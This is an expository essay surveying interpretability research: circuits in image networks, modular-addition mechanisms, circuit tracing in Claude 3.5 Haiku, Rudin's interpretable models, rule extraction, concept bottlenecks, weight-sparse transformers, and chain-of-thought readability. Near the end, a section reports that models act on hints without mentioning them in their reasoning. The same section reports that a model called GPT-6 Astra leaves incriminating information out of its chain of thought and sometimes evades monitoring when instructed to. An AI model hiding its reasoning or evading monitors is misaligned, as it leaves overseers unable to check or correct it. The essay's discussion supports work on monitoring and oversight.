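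2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand those too. One circuit in InceptionV1, for instance, detects cars by combining a response to windows in the upper part of a region with a response to wheels in the lower part.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative. They compared them to the three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's first two claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form the way crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues' own third claim had the least support. They had seen a few simple features recur in several image networks and described this evidence as anecdotal. If the claim is false, people can still read networks, but they have to work out each new one from scratch.

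As evidence for the first claim, they cited thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, most of which they came to understand. They acknowledged exceptions, such as a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Five years later, Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) made a more ambitious case. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, repeated Olah's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for growth but cannot foresee the exact structure that results. He bet that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan, reliably diagnosing faults in even very advanced models, and he gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems this way by 2027. He wrote that researchers had so far found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and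 that a model probably contains millions, so the forecast depends on methods improving a great deal. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the forecast, since he expected interpretability to give Anthropic an advantage with customers who need explanations.

### From choosing units to testing an account

The work on InceptionV1 illustrates the method. An investigator first chooses the units of the explanation. Single neurons are the simplest choice, but if a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a direction that combines many neurons may work better.

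Next, the investigator finds out what each unit responds to. Olah and colleagues did this for a family of neurons that seemed to detect curves. They collected the photographs that activated each neuron most, generated images by computer to activate it as strongly as possible, and drew artificial curves at many angles. When they rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron's activation gradually fell and the neuron for the next orientation became active.

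They then read the weights to trace how the units influence one another. Each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a five-by-five grid of weights that covers neighbouring positions in the image. Along the line of the curve, the weights are positive for earlier detectors with a similar orientation and negative for those with the opposite orientation. The later detector thus adds up the evidence for short pieces of the curve at each point along its path.

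The account now needs to be tested by changing something inside the network and comparing the result with a prediction. Outputs alone are not enough, because the two small networks for boxes and cylinders give the same four labels. Suppose someone thinks that a network has one hidden unit for red cylinders and another for blue boxes. If that is right, setting the second unit to 0 should change the label of blue boxes to 0 and leave the other three labels unchanged. This happens in the detector network. In the counting network, setting the first hidden unit to 0 changes three outputs, and setting the second to 0 changes only the output for red boxes, from 0 to 2. Neither result fits the account, so it is false of the counting network.

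This kind of test also answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's warning that a diagram's labels may have nothing to do with how a network runs. Erasing the label "blue box" doesn't change how the network runs, but if the label lets someone predict what deleting the unit will do, it describes something the network depends on. Olah and colleagues ran a stronger test on the curve detectors. They used their understanding of the circuit to write a set of weights by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

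### Addition on a circle

A small network that adds numbers is one of the most complete cases so far. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a miniature version of the design behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers in training. It soon memorised those pairs but got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. A network that had only memorised its examples could not have done this, so it must have learned some procedure that researchers could look for.

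Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. It multiplies the number a by w = 2πk/113, where k is a fixed whole number, and represents the angle wa by its cosine and sine. For k = 14, the number 100 lands at about 140° on the circle and the number 50 at about 70°. The attention step and the hidden units then combine the two numbers according to the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

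sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The first gives (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940), or about −0.864, which is the cosine of about 210°. So the network has added the angles. The count starts again after a full circle, as "modulo 113" requires.

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). The right answer scores 1, the highest possible. A single value of k is not enough because some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network uses five values. The table gives the scores for the right answer, 37, and a wrong one, 45.

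| k | Score of 37 | Score of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

With k = 14 alone the two answers are almost tied. All five waves peak together only at the right answer, and elsewhere they partly cancel. (The real network gives some of the five more weight than others.)

The investigators could have imposed an account this neat on the numbers, so they tested it in several ways. They looked for repeating patterns in the vectors for the 113 numbers and found only six values of k present to any real extent. The later layers used five of them. The weights that turn hidden activations into scores were almost entirely a combination of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five values. Along each direction, the activations followed the predicted cosine or sine of w(a+b), which explained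 between 93% and 98% of their variation.

They also found that deleting the five key values reduced the network to guessing, while deleting all the others slightly improved its performance. They then replaced the network's scores, nearly one and a half million over all pairs and candidates, with a formula that has one fitted number for each value of k. The error on unseen pairs fell from 0.00000024 to 0.000000047, so what the formula leaves out was apparently making the network slightly worse.

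Knowing the mechanism also let them track its development during training, which they could not do from the network's answers alone. Throughout training, they measured performance with the key values deleted, and again with everything else deleted. The circular method grew steadily while the network still failed on new pairs. Performance on those pairs jumped suddenly only later, as training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

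This representation is fully distributed, since no unit stands for the number 50 and all the sums share the same weights. Reading the weights one at a time would reveal nothing, but an almost exact rule relates the angles. The result shows that a distributed code can be readable. It is weaker evidence against Smolensky's claim about everyday concepts, because people rarely use cosines to add and the researchers chose a task whose mathematics was already well understood.

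### The same sums by another route

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some use a different method. They called the method described above the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points instead of adding their angles.

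A twelve-hour clock face shows why this works. The pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The pizza method works poorly for pairs of opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre, whatever their sum. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

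The pizza method's weak spot makes it detectable, because its formula for the score contains an extra factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, that shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in a network and removed the rest. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with only one circle left and 91% with three, so the circles compensate for one another's failures.

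The networks learned different methods because their designs differed. The clock method has to multiply two inputs, which attention can do, whereas the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ReLU units provide easily. The network that learned the pizza method had fixed attention. An explanation of one network therefore has to be tested again before it is applied to another, even if the task is the same and the design is nearly the same. Whether the clock and the pizza count as two methods depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of a single, more abstract procedure, and *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that they reach the same result through different intermediate steps.

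Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they do it by adding on a circle. Researchers had looked for a few key waves in these networks and found all the possible waves at once. For a time this looked like a failure of the programme, because it suggested a method that people could not interpret so easily. The paper attributes the result to the choice of analysis, which arranged the numbers by size. They can instead be arranged by exponent. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, because 9 and 81 leave the remainders 2 and 4. Multiplying 2 by 4 therefore amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 4. When the analyst arranges the numbers by these exponents, a few waves are enough to describe what the network does.

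The finding weakens any argument that a network has no structure because people looked and saw none. It is less reassuring about messier tasks, because the right arrangement of the inputs came from number theory here, and nobody has a comparable theory for a task like judging whether an email is rude.

### Tracing one answer through a language model

Language models are much harder to analyze, partly because most of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic has published two papers on a method for doing so. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how the method works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model.

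Each layer of a language model contains an attention step and a block of ordinary neurons. The researchers first trained a substitute network to reproduce the output of every block using its own units, called features. Training penalised the substitute both for differing from the original and for having many features active at once, which pushed it towards features with one recognisable meaning. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features. On average, about 235 of them were active at each token, and the reconstruction error was still about 22%. The researchers labelled features by reading the texts that activated them.

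For a particular prompt, they then correct the substitute's errors by adding "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also hold the attention patterns at their values in the original. The substitute then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Holding attention fixed also makes the input to each feature a sum, in which every earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed weight, so the researchers can calculate how much each feature added to each later one.

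A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph. Even for a short prompt, it can have millions of connections. Software removes the less important ones, typically eliminating nine-tenths of the nodes and losing a fifth of the behaviour explained. The researchers group related features by hand.

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized the whole sentence, or it might work out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital, and the two groups together promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

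These findings describe the substitute, so the researchers tested them on Haiku itself by pushing groups of features to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital.

They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the suppression results, because damage to a network can produce wrong answers for many reasons, but only an account with an intermediate step for the state predicts "Sacramento".

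### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Haiku adds two-digit numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with its exact last digit, a method few people would guess. For 36 + 59, some features respond to the approximate sizes of the numbers and activate a feature for sums near 92. Others respond only to the last digits, and a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for sums ending in 5. The model combines these to answer 95.

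Ameisen and colleagues argue that the features about pairs of digits have to exist. Suppose one feature detected "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But its input is a weighted sum, with one contribution from each digit, so its inputs for those two cases add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both above zero, at least one of the others must be too, and the feature would respond to a wrong sum. The model therefore has to recognise the pair before it looks up the sum. The same reasoning showed that the network for boxes and cylinders needs hidden units.

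The interventions mostly agreed with this account. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 shut down the pathway for last digits but left the pathway for size mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers warned against making too much of such numbers.

More convincing evidence came from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in citations of scientific journals. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and a model can predict that year by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began, which for *Polymer* ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. They had worked out the feature's function using only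 plain sums, and it had the same function in citations.

### How much chosen examples can prove

Anyone who tries enough prompts will find some that yield a plausible explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and they decided for themselves what counted as satisfying. They published a selection of the successes, which they call a biased sample, and say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

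A few successes are enough for some purposes. The swap from Texas to California, for instance, is a good counterexample to Saba's claim that no one can ever explain a network's output in terms of the original components of its input. The examples are much less help to someone who wants to know why a model gave an answer that nobody has studied, and they give much less support to Amodei's hope for a scan that finds most faults.

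The quarter is also unlikely to be typical of the rest. Because the method freezes attention, it tends to fail when the answer depends mainly on how the model chooses what to attend to. For example, when asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the model picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this choice to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model recognised the right year. The researchers investigated further and found other features that seem to mark the correct option, but they could only guess at much of the mechanism.

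Some of the evidence depends less on selection. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible last word, such as "rabbit", are often active before the second line begins. The researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems picked at random, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence that the graphs assign to one feature over another with the effect of deleting the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

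Other measurements were worse. A change had reasonably similar effects in the corrected substitute and the original one layer later, but the effects differed more over the following layers. The substitute also does much worse without its corrections. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts that the model predicted correctly but without high confidence. The substitute's most likely next word matched the original's only half the time.

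The researchers also chose how strongly to change a group of features in each intervention, and they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement between graph and model is guaranteed, because the procedure holds some intermediate activations at the values the graph implies. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's final output, which the procedure does not fix in advance.

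The researchers chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, which is a safeguard, but they did not register their hypotheses or compare results blind. A stricter test would draw the prompts at random, have the investigators predict in writing how each intervention will change the output, and count every prompt without a usable graph as a failure. The researchers estimate that about three quarters of prompts might lack a usable graph.

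## The view that understanding requires symbols or a design made to be read

Because trained networks are hard to decipher, some researchers would replace them with models that people can read from the start. Others would translate a network into rules, or constrain its training so that it comes out simpler. Walid Saba proposes making networks one module among several that reason in symbols, arguing that an explanation needs the original components of the input. Other supporters of these approaches have the more practical concern that people who rely on a system's answers should be able to check how it reached them.

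### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for replacing black boxes with interpretable models, whose form people can follow, in areas such as parole, bail and medicine. She objects to keeping a black box and explaining it with a second model that imitates it. The second model has to be wrong somewhere, she argues, because if it agreed with the black box completely, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the judge or doctor can't tell which explanations are wrong.

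An imitation can also match a model's outputs but misrepresent how the model produces them. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear. A linear imitation might therefore use race to compensate for its errors about age, even if COMPAS never uses race.

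She would prefer a model such as this one, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from data:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:                predict arrest
else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences:    predict arrest
else if more than 3 prior offences:             predict arrest
else:                                           predict no arrest
```

CORELS looks for the rule list that minimizes the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a constant times the number of rules. If the constant is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that typing errors in 1% of the entries would put a mistake in more than half of all COMPAS surveys. With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%. A defendant can check the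 list against his own record, and can also see that his sex may count against him and object.

This comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it looks, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring contest is more relevant. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but Rudin and her colleagues entered a readable model instead. It won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model.

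Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, mainly for data that already consists of meaningful quantities, such as age or debt. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team more, because it exposed errors in the data. She also suspects, more generally, that accurate and readable models exist, because a finite dataset usually allows many different models that are about equally accurate, and a large and varied set of models probably includes a simple one. She accepts that finding the simple model can be a very hard computation.

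Rudin's dilemma, that an explanation is either wrong or makes the black box redundant, applies to explanations that try to reproduce everything a model does. A partial explanation can be true without replacing the model. For example, replacing the representation of Texas with that of California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku revealed a real step in one of its answers. But a court needs an explanation for every defendant, so a method that works on only some inputs doesn't address her concern. She suggests that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

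### Translating a network into rules

Translation keeps the network and adds a readable description of it. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented an algorithm called TREPAN, which turns a network into a decision tree, a series of questions that branch until they reach an answer. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on its training examples and record its answers. The tree has to reproduce these answers, including the wrong ones.
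2. Choose the leaf of the tree where another question could do the most good. TREPAN multiplies the share of inputs that reach each leaf by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf that receives 10% of inputs and gets half of them wrong scores 0.05, so it comes before a leaf that receives 40% and gets a tenth of them wrong, which scores 0.04.
3. Pick the question that best separates the network's answers at that leaf. It can have the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?" Few training examples may reach a leaf deep in the tree, so TREPAN invents more that satisfy the earlier questions and runs the network on them. It considers at least 1,000 examples for each question.
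4. Stop dividing a leaf when it very probably contains only one kind of answer, and stop altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik judged the trees partly by their fidelity, the share of test inputs on which a tree and its network give the same answer. They used four datasets and networks with at most 40 hidden units. The table also gives the accuracy of trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data.

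| Data | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of C4.5 tree | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four datasets, with an average of only 9 to 12 questions. This suggests a use for black boxes that Rudin could accept, which is to train a network, extract a tree from it, and use only the tree in practice. On the heart disease data, the tree would be 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the network.

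The trees are less convincing as descriptions of the networks. The tree for promoters agreed with the correct answers more often than with the network, so it describes promoters better than it describes the network. High fidelity can hide this problem, because a tree that always gave the correct answer would have 95% fidelity to a network that is right 95% of the time, yet would reproduce none of its mistakes. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents another extraction method, therefore measures fidelity separately on the inputs that the network gets wrong, since people often want explanations to find errors.

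Even perfect fidelity doesn't show that the rules describe how a network works. The nested if-statements for boxes and cylinders agree with both the counting network and the detector network on all four objects, but the two networks work differently. They give different outputs for the purple block with rounded edges, so no single set of rules can match both there.

Defenders of extraction can reply that they promised only a description that gives the same answers as the network, and that this is enough for someone who wants to predict the network on familiar kinds of input. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) supports this use with a guarantee. The user chooses a maximum rate of disagreement between the tree and the network and a level of confidence, and a formula gives the amount of training data the tree needs to meet them. The paper applies the method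 to language models based on BERT, an older design, to study gender bias. The guarantee holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, not for unusual inputs, where a user may most need a prediction.

Some extraction methods do use a network's internal activations. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its hidden activations after each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes work from the 1990s that sorted these activations into groups and treated each group as a state of a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to what it reads. Suppose a network has to report whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. If its activations fall into two groups, and reading a 1 always moves it to the other group while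 reading a 0 leaves it where it is, the automaton has two states, "even" and "odd". An investigator can test this description by replacing an activation vector halfway through the string with one from the other group. If the description is right, the final answer should flip.

### A network that recognises and a program that reasons

A neuro-symbolic system uses symbols while it runs, so people don't have to translate a finished network into symbols. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that combine deep learning with symbolic explanation. About 29% extracted symbols from trained networks, 26% introduced symbolic knowledge during training, and 45% built hybrids of neural and symbolic systems. Research has shifted towards hybrids since 2020. However, few of the studies tested the explanations on people, so there is little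 direct evidence that hybrids are easier for users to understand.

In one common kind of hybrid, a network recognises what is in the input and a logic program draws conclusions from it. To sort photographs of boxes and cylinders, for example, the network could estimate the probabilities that the object is red and that it is a box. The program would contain two rules:

```
label 1 if red and not box
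label 1 if box and not red
```

If the network gives 0.9 for "red" and 0.2 for "box", and the program treats these as independent, the first rule contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The probability of label 1 is their sum, 0.74, almost all of which comes from the chance that the object is a red cylinder. Raising "red" from 0.9 to 1 would raise the result from 0.74 to 0.8, so training can use the rules to adjust the network even when only the correct label is given.

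The main objection is that the network is as opaque as before. The program explains how "red" leads to the label, but nobody knows why the network gave 0.9 for "red". The network may also apply the wrong symbols. For example, it could swap red with blue and box with cylinder. It would then describe a red cylinder as a blue box, which the program correctly gives label 1, and a red box as a blue cylinder, which the program correctly gives label 0. Because all four labels come out right, training on labels alone would not correct the swap, and every explanation the system gives would be false.

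Still, a person looking at the photographs would notice this error immediately, without knowing anything about the network's weights. Hybrids therefore have an advantage in tasks where people can check the recognised facts themselves. The advantage is smaller if the network recognises something people can't see, such as an early sign of disease that doctors miss. Developers can also prevent the mix-up by training the network on the correct colours and shapes as well as the labels.

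### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

Concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2020, make this extra training part of the design. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having a first network that predicts named concepts from the input and a second part that predicts the answer from those concepts. To identify a bird, the model might first predict whether it has a red wing and a hooked beak. Every training example needs labels for both the concepts and the answer. A user can inspect the predicted concepts, correct a wrong one and see the answer change.

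The strict version of this design often performs worse than an ordinary network, because the list of concepts is usually incomplete. If the list covers wings and beaks but not tails, the second part cannot distinguish two species that differ only in their tails. Designers have therefore added unnamed numbers that carry further information to the second part. This improves accuracy, but the named concepts no longer fully explain the answer.

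The values of the named concepts can also carry extra information, which researchers call concept leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that has to output "male" encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". For instance, 0.91 could indicate one team and 0.93 another, while a user would read both as "young". Rounding the values to yes or no reduces leakage, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that a weaker form remains.

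Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model's answers worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it by comparing the model with the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. If that predictor could be right 80% of the time and the model is right 90%, the extra ten points must come from something other than the concepts' stated meanings. The paper proposes to reduce leakage by fixing in advance which concepts may influence one another and which may influence the answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) adds that a concept can leak information about other concepts as well as about the answer, and scores each separately.

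A recent reply is that some leakage is harmless. According to Verghese and colleagues, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, one of their co-authors, proposed two conditions for this in a 2026 paper. The unnamed numbers should contain everything relevant that the named concepts miss, and information about each named concept should stay in that concept's own value. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can still increase the average error by any amount, even if the second condition holds exactly and the first very nearly holds.

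A correction might backfire. Suppose a network often mistakes red for blue in dim light, and its unnamed numbers have come to mean "dim light, so reverse the colour". The final label is then right. If a user changes "blue" to "red", the network's second part still reverses the colour, and the label becomes wrong.

Partial corrections can do harm even without leakage. If the network sees a red box as a blue cylinder, the rule still gives it the correct label, 0. Correcting only the colour turns it into a red cylinder, with the wrong label, 1. This matters in practice because a model may have hundreds of concepts, and users will check only a few. Verghese and colleagues added a training penalty for every correction along the way that makes the answer worse. Combined with an existing penalty for errors that remain once all the concepts are correct, it made harmful corrections much rarer and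 much less damaging without reducing accuracy, though they don't claim to have eliminated them.

### Networks with most weights set to zero

Constrained training needs no list of concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. A neuron with so few connections has less opportunity to take part in many unrelated computations. (Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, look for sparse features after an ordinary network has finished training.)

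The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it with every other part frozen at its average activation. At the same overall performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary, dense ones. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

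One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron activates positively for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections and does the task almost perfectly.

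Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It responds to each opening bracket, averages this response over the preceding text, and uses a high average as a sign that the list is inside another list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and lead the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. Long lists did cause this error, including in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had observed is better evidence of understanding than a diagram of the circuit.

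*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, but it does not find this in the dense comparison models. This would differ markedly from ordinary networks, such as the two box-and-cylinder networks, in which no single number represented the rule.

These examples are favourable cases, though. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they seemed simple, and spent about a day examining each by hand. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the description add another 1,217. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

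Training can also undo the effect of a constraint that covers only part of a network. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier design that made the neurons in a layer compete, so that a few dominated. Those few had clearer meanings, but the others kept many features mixed together at low activations, which a later step amplified again. As with concept leakage, the readable part became clearer while other information passed through the others.

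### Whether the performance gap is closing

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better methods could reduce some of the extra computation, but current chips are also much faster at multiplying full matrices than at skipping scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to be nearly as efficient as dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to build the most capable language models this way.

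Larger sparse models performed better and had smaller circuits when the number of nonzero weights was held constant. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a problem in 2026. They also describe models whose attention steps use only a few earlier tokens and whose performance is close to the original. These models lose less performance partly because only one component is made sparse. Another design, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, learns a simple curve for each connection, which a researcher can plot and sometimes replace with a formula. Nobody has convincingly demonstrated this design at the size of a large language model.

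Because sparse models are inefficient, Gao and colleagues propose using a sparse model to interpret a dense one. They trained the two side by side, with "bridges" that convert the activations of one into those of the other at every stage. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. A bridged model has to match the dense model's internal activations as well as its answers, which is a stricter requirement than TREPAN's measure of fidelity. The results are preliminary and come from a single dense model with four layers.

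The gap therefore depends on the task. Rudin found little or no gap when the inputs were already meaningful quantities, and the 2026 results on concept models suggest that designers can make corrections safer without giving up accuracy. In general language modelling, the gap is still very large. Rudin's proposed ban would not affect current chatbots, because it applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists.

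## The view that a system can describe its own processing in words

Unlike the networks of the 1980s, large language models can write, so some researchers hope that the models will translate much of their own processing into human terms. A model might reason in sentences that a person can follow or answer questions about its internal state, and a copy of it might learn to turn its activations into English. Users could read the results without knowing anything about vectors, and developers could keep the dense networks that perform best. However, a model trained on human writing can also produce a convincing but false account of its processing.

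### Reasoning written out as text

The text that a reasoning model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. The design of language models gives some reason to expect this text to reveal part of the reasoning. For each token, activations pass upwards through a fixed number of layers. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, but only from lower layers, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only through the text, when the token that the model writes becomes part of its next input.

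Suppose a network has 60 layers, and each layer can do one step of arithmetic on the previous layer's result. The model can finish a calculation of three successive steps without writing anything down. A calculation of 200 successive steps takes at least four passes through the network, so the model has to write down an intermediate result at least three times. People can read those results if the model writes them in a form they understand.

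Many answers don't need long calculations, and for those the chain of thought may not influence the answer. Šekrst and Geld (2026) summarise the evidence in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. When researchers cut a chain of thought short or inserted errors into it, the model often gave the same answer as before, so in those cases the answer did not depend on those steps.

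Other experiments add hints to prompts. In one from 2025, Anthropic scored reasoning models on whether they mentioned using the hints. Suppose a model picks B without a hint, and C when the prompt contains a remark pointing to C. If this happens reliably, the hint is changing the answer, and an accurate account of the reasoning has to mention it. Šekrst and Geld report that models act on such hints even when their chains of thought never mention them. But following a hint takes very little computation, so these results don't show that a model could also leave out the steps of a long calculation.

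Developers use chains of thought to monitor their models, and this may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's "monitorability has decreased" relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has seen no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that take little reasoning, as the argument about long calculations would predict. It concludes that developers also need ways to audit a model that don't rely on its chain of thought.

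The argument also depends on the network's design. A looped transformer sends activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can carry out longer calculations without writing any text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm that Astra uses this design. They worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

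### Reading a layer through the output vocabulary

A model chooses its next token by multiplying the last layer's activation by a matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The simplest way to put an earlier activation into words is to multiply it by the same matrix, a technique called the logit lens. This assumes that all layers store information in the same way. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, and in the last layer the first is the score for "spider" and the second the score for "ant". An activation of (2, 1) there means "spider". If an earlier layer stores the same information in reverse order, as (1, 2), the logit lens gives "ant".

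Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, correct for such differences. They calculate how a small change to each number in an earlier activation would change each number in the last layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones, and average the results over 1,000 prompts. In the example, the average would show that the two numbers change places on the way up, so the corrected reading is "spider". Mathematicians call a table of such effects a Jacobian matrix, so the researchers named their method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It scores the tokens like this:

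scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here h is the activation, J is the table of average effects, "norm" rescales the result, and W is the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. The logit lens is the same formula without J. Sorting the scores ranks words by how strongly the activation tends to make the model output them, now or later. Because J is an average over many prompts, a word can rank high even if the model isn't about to output it.

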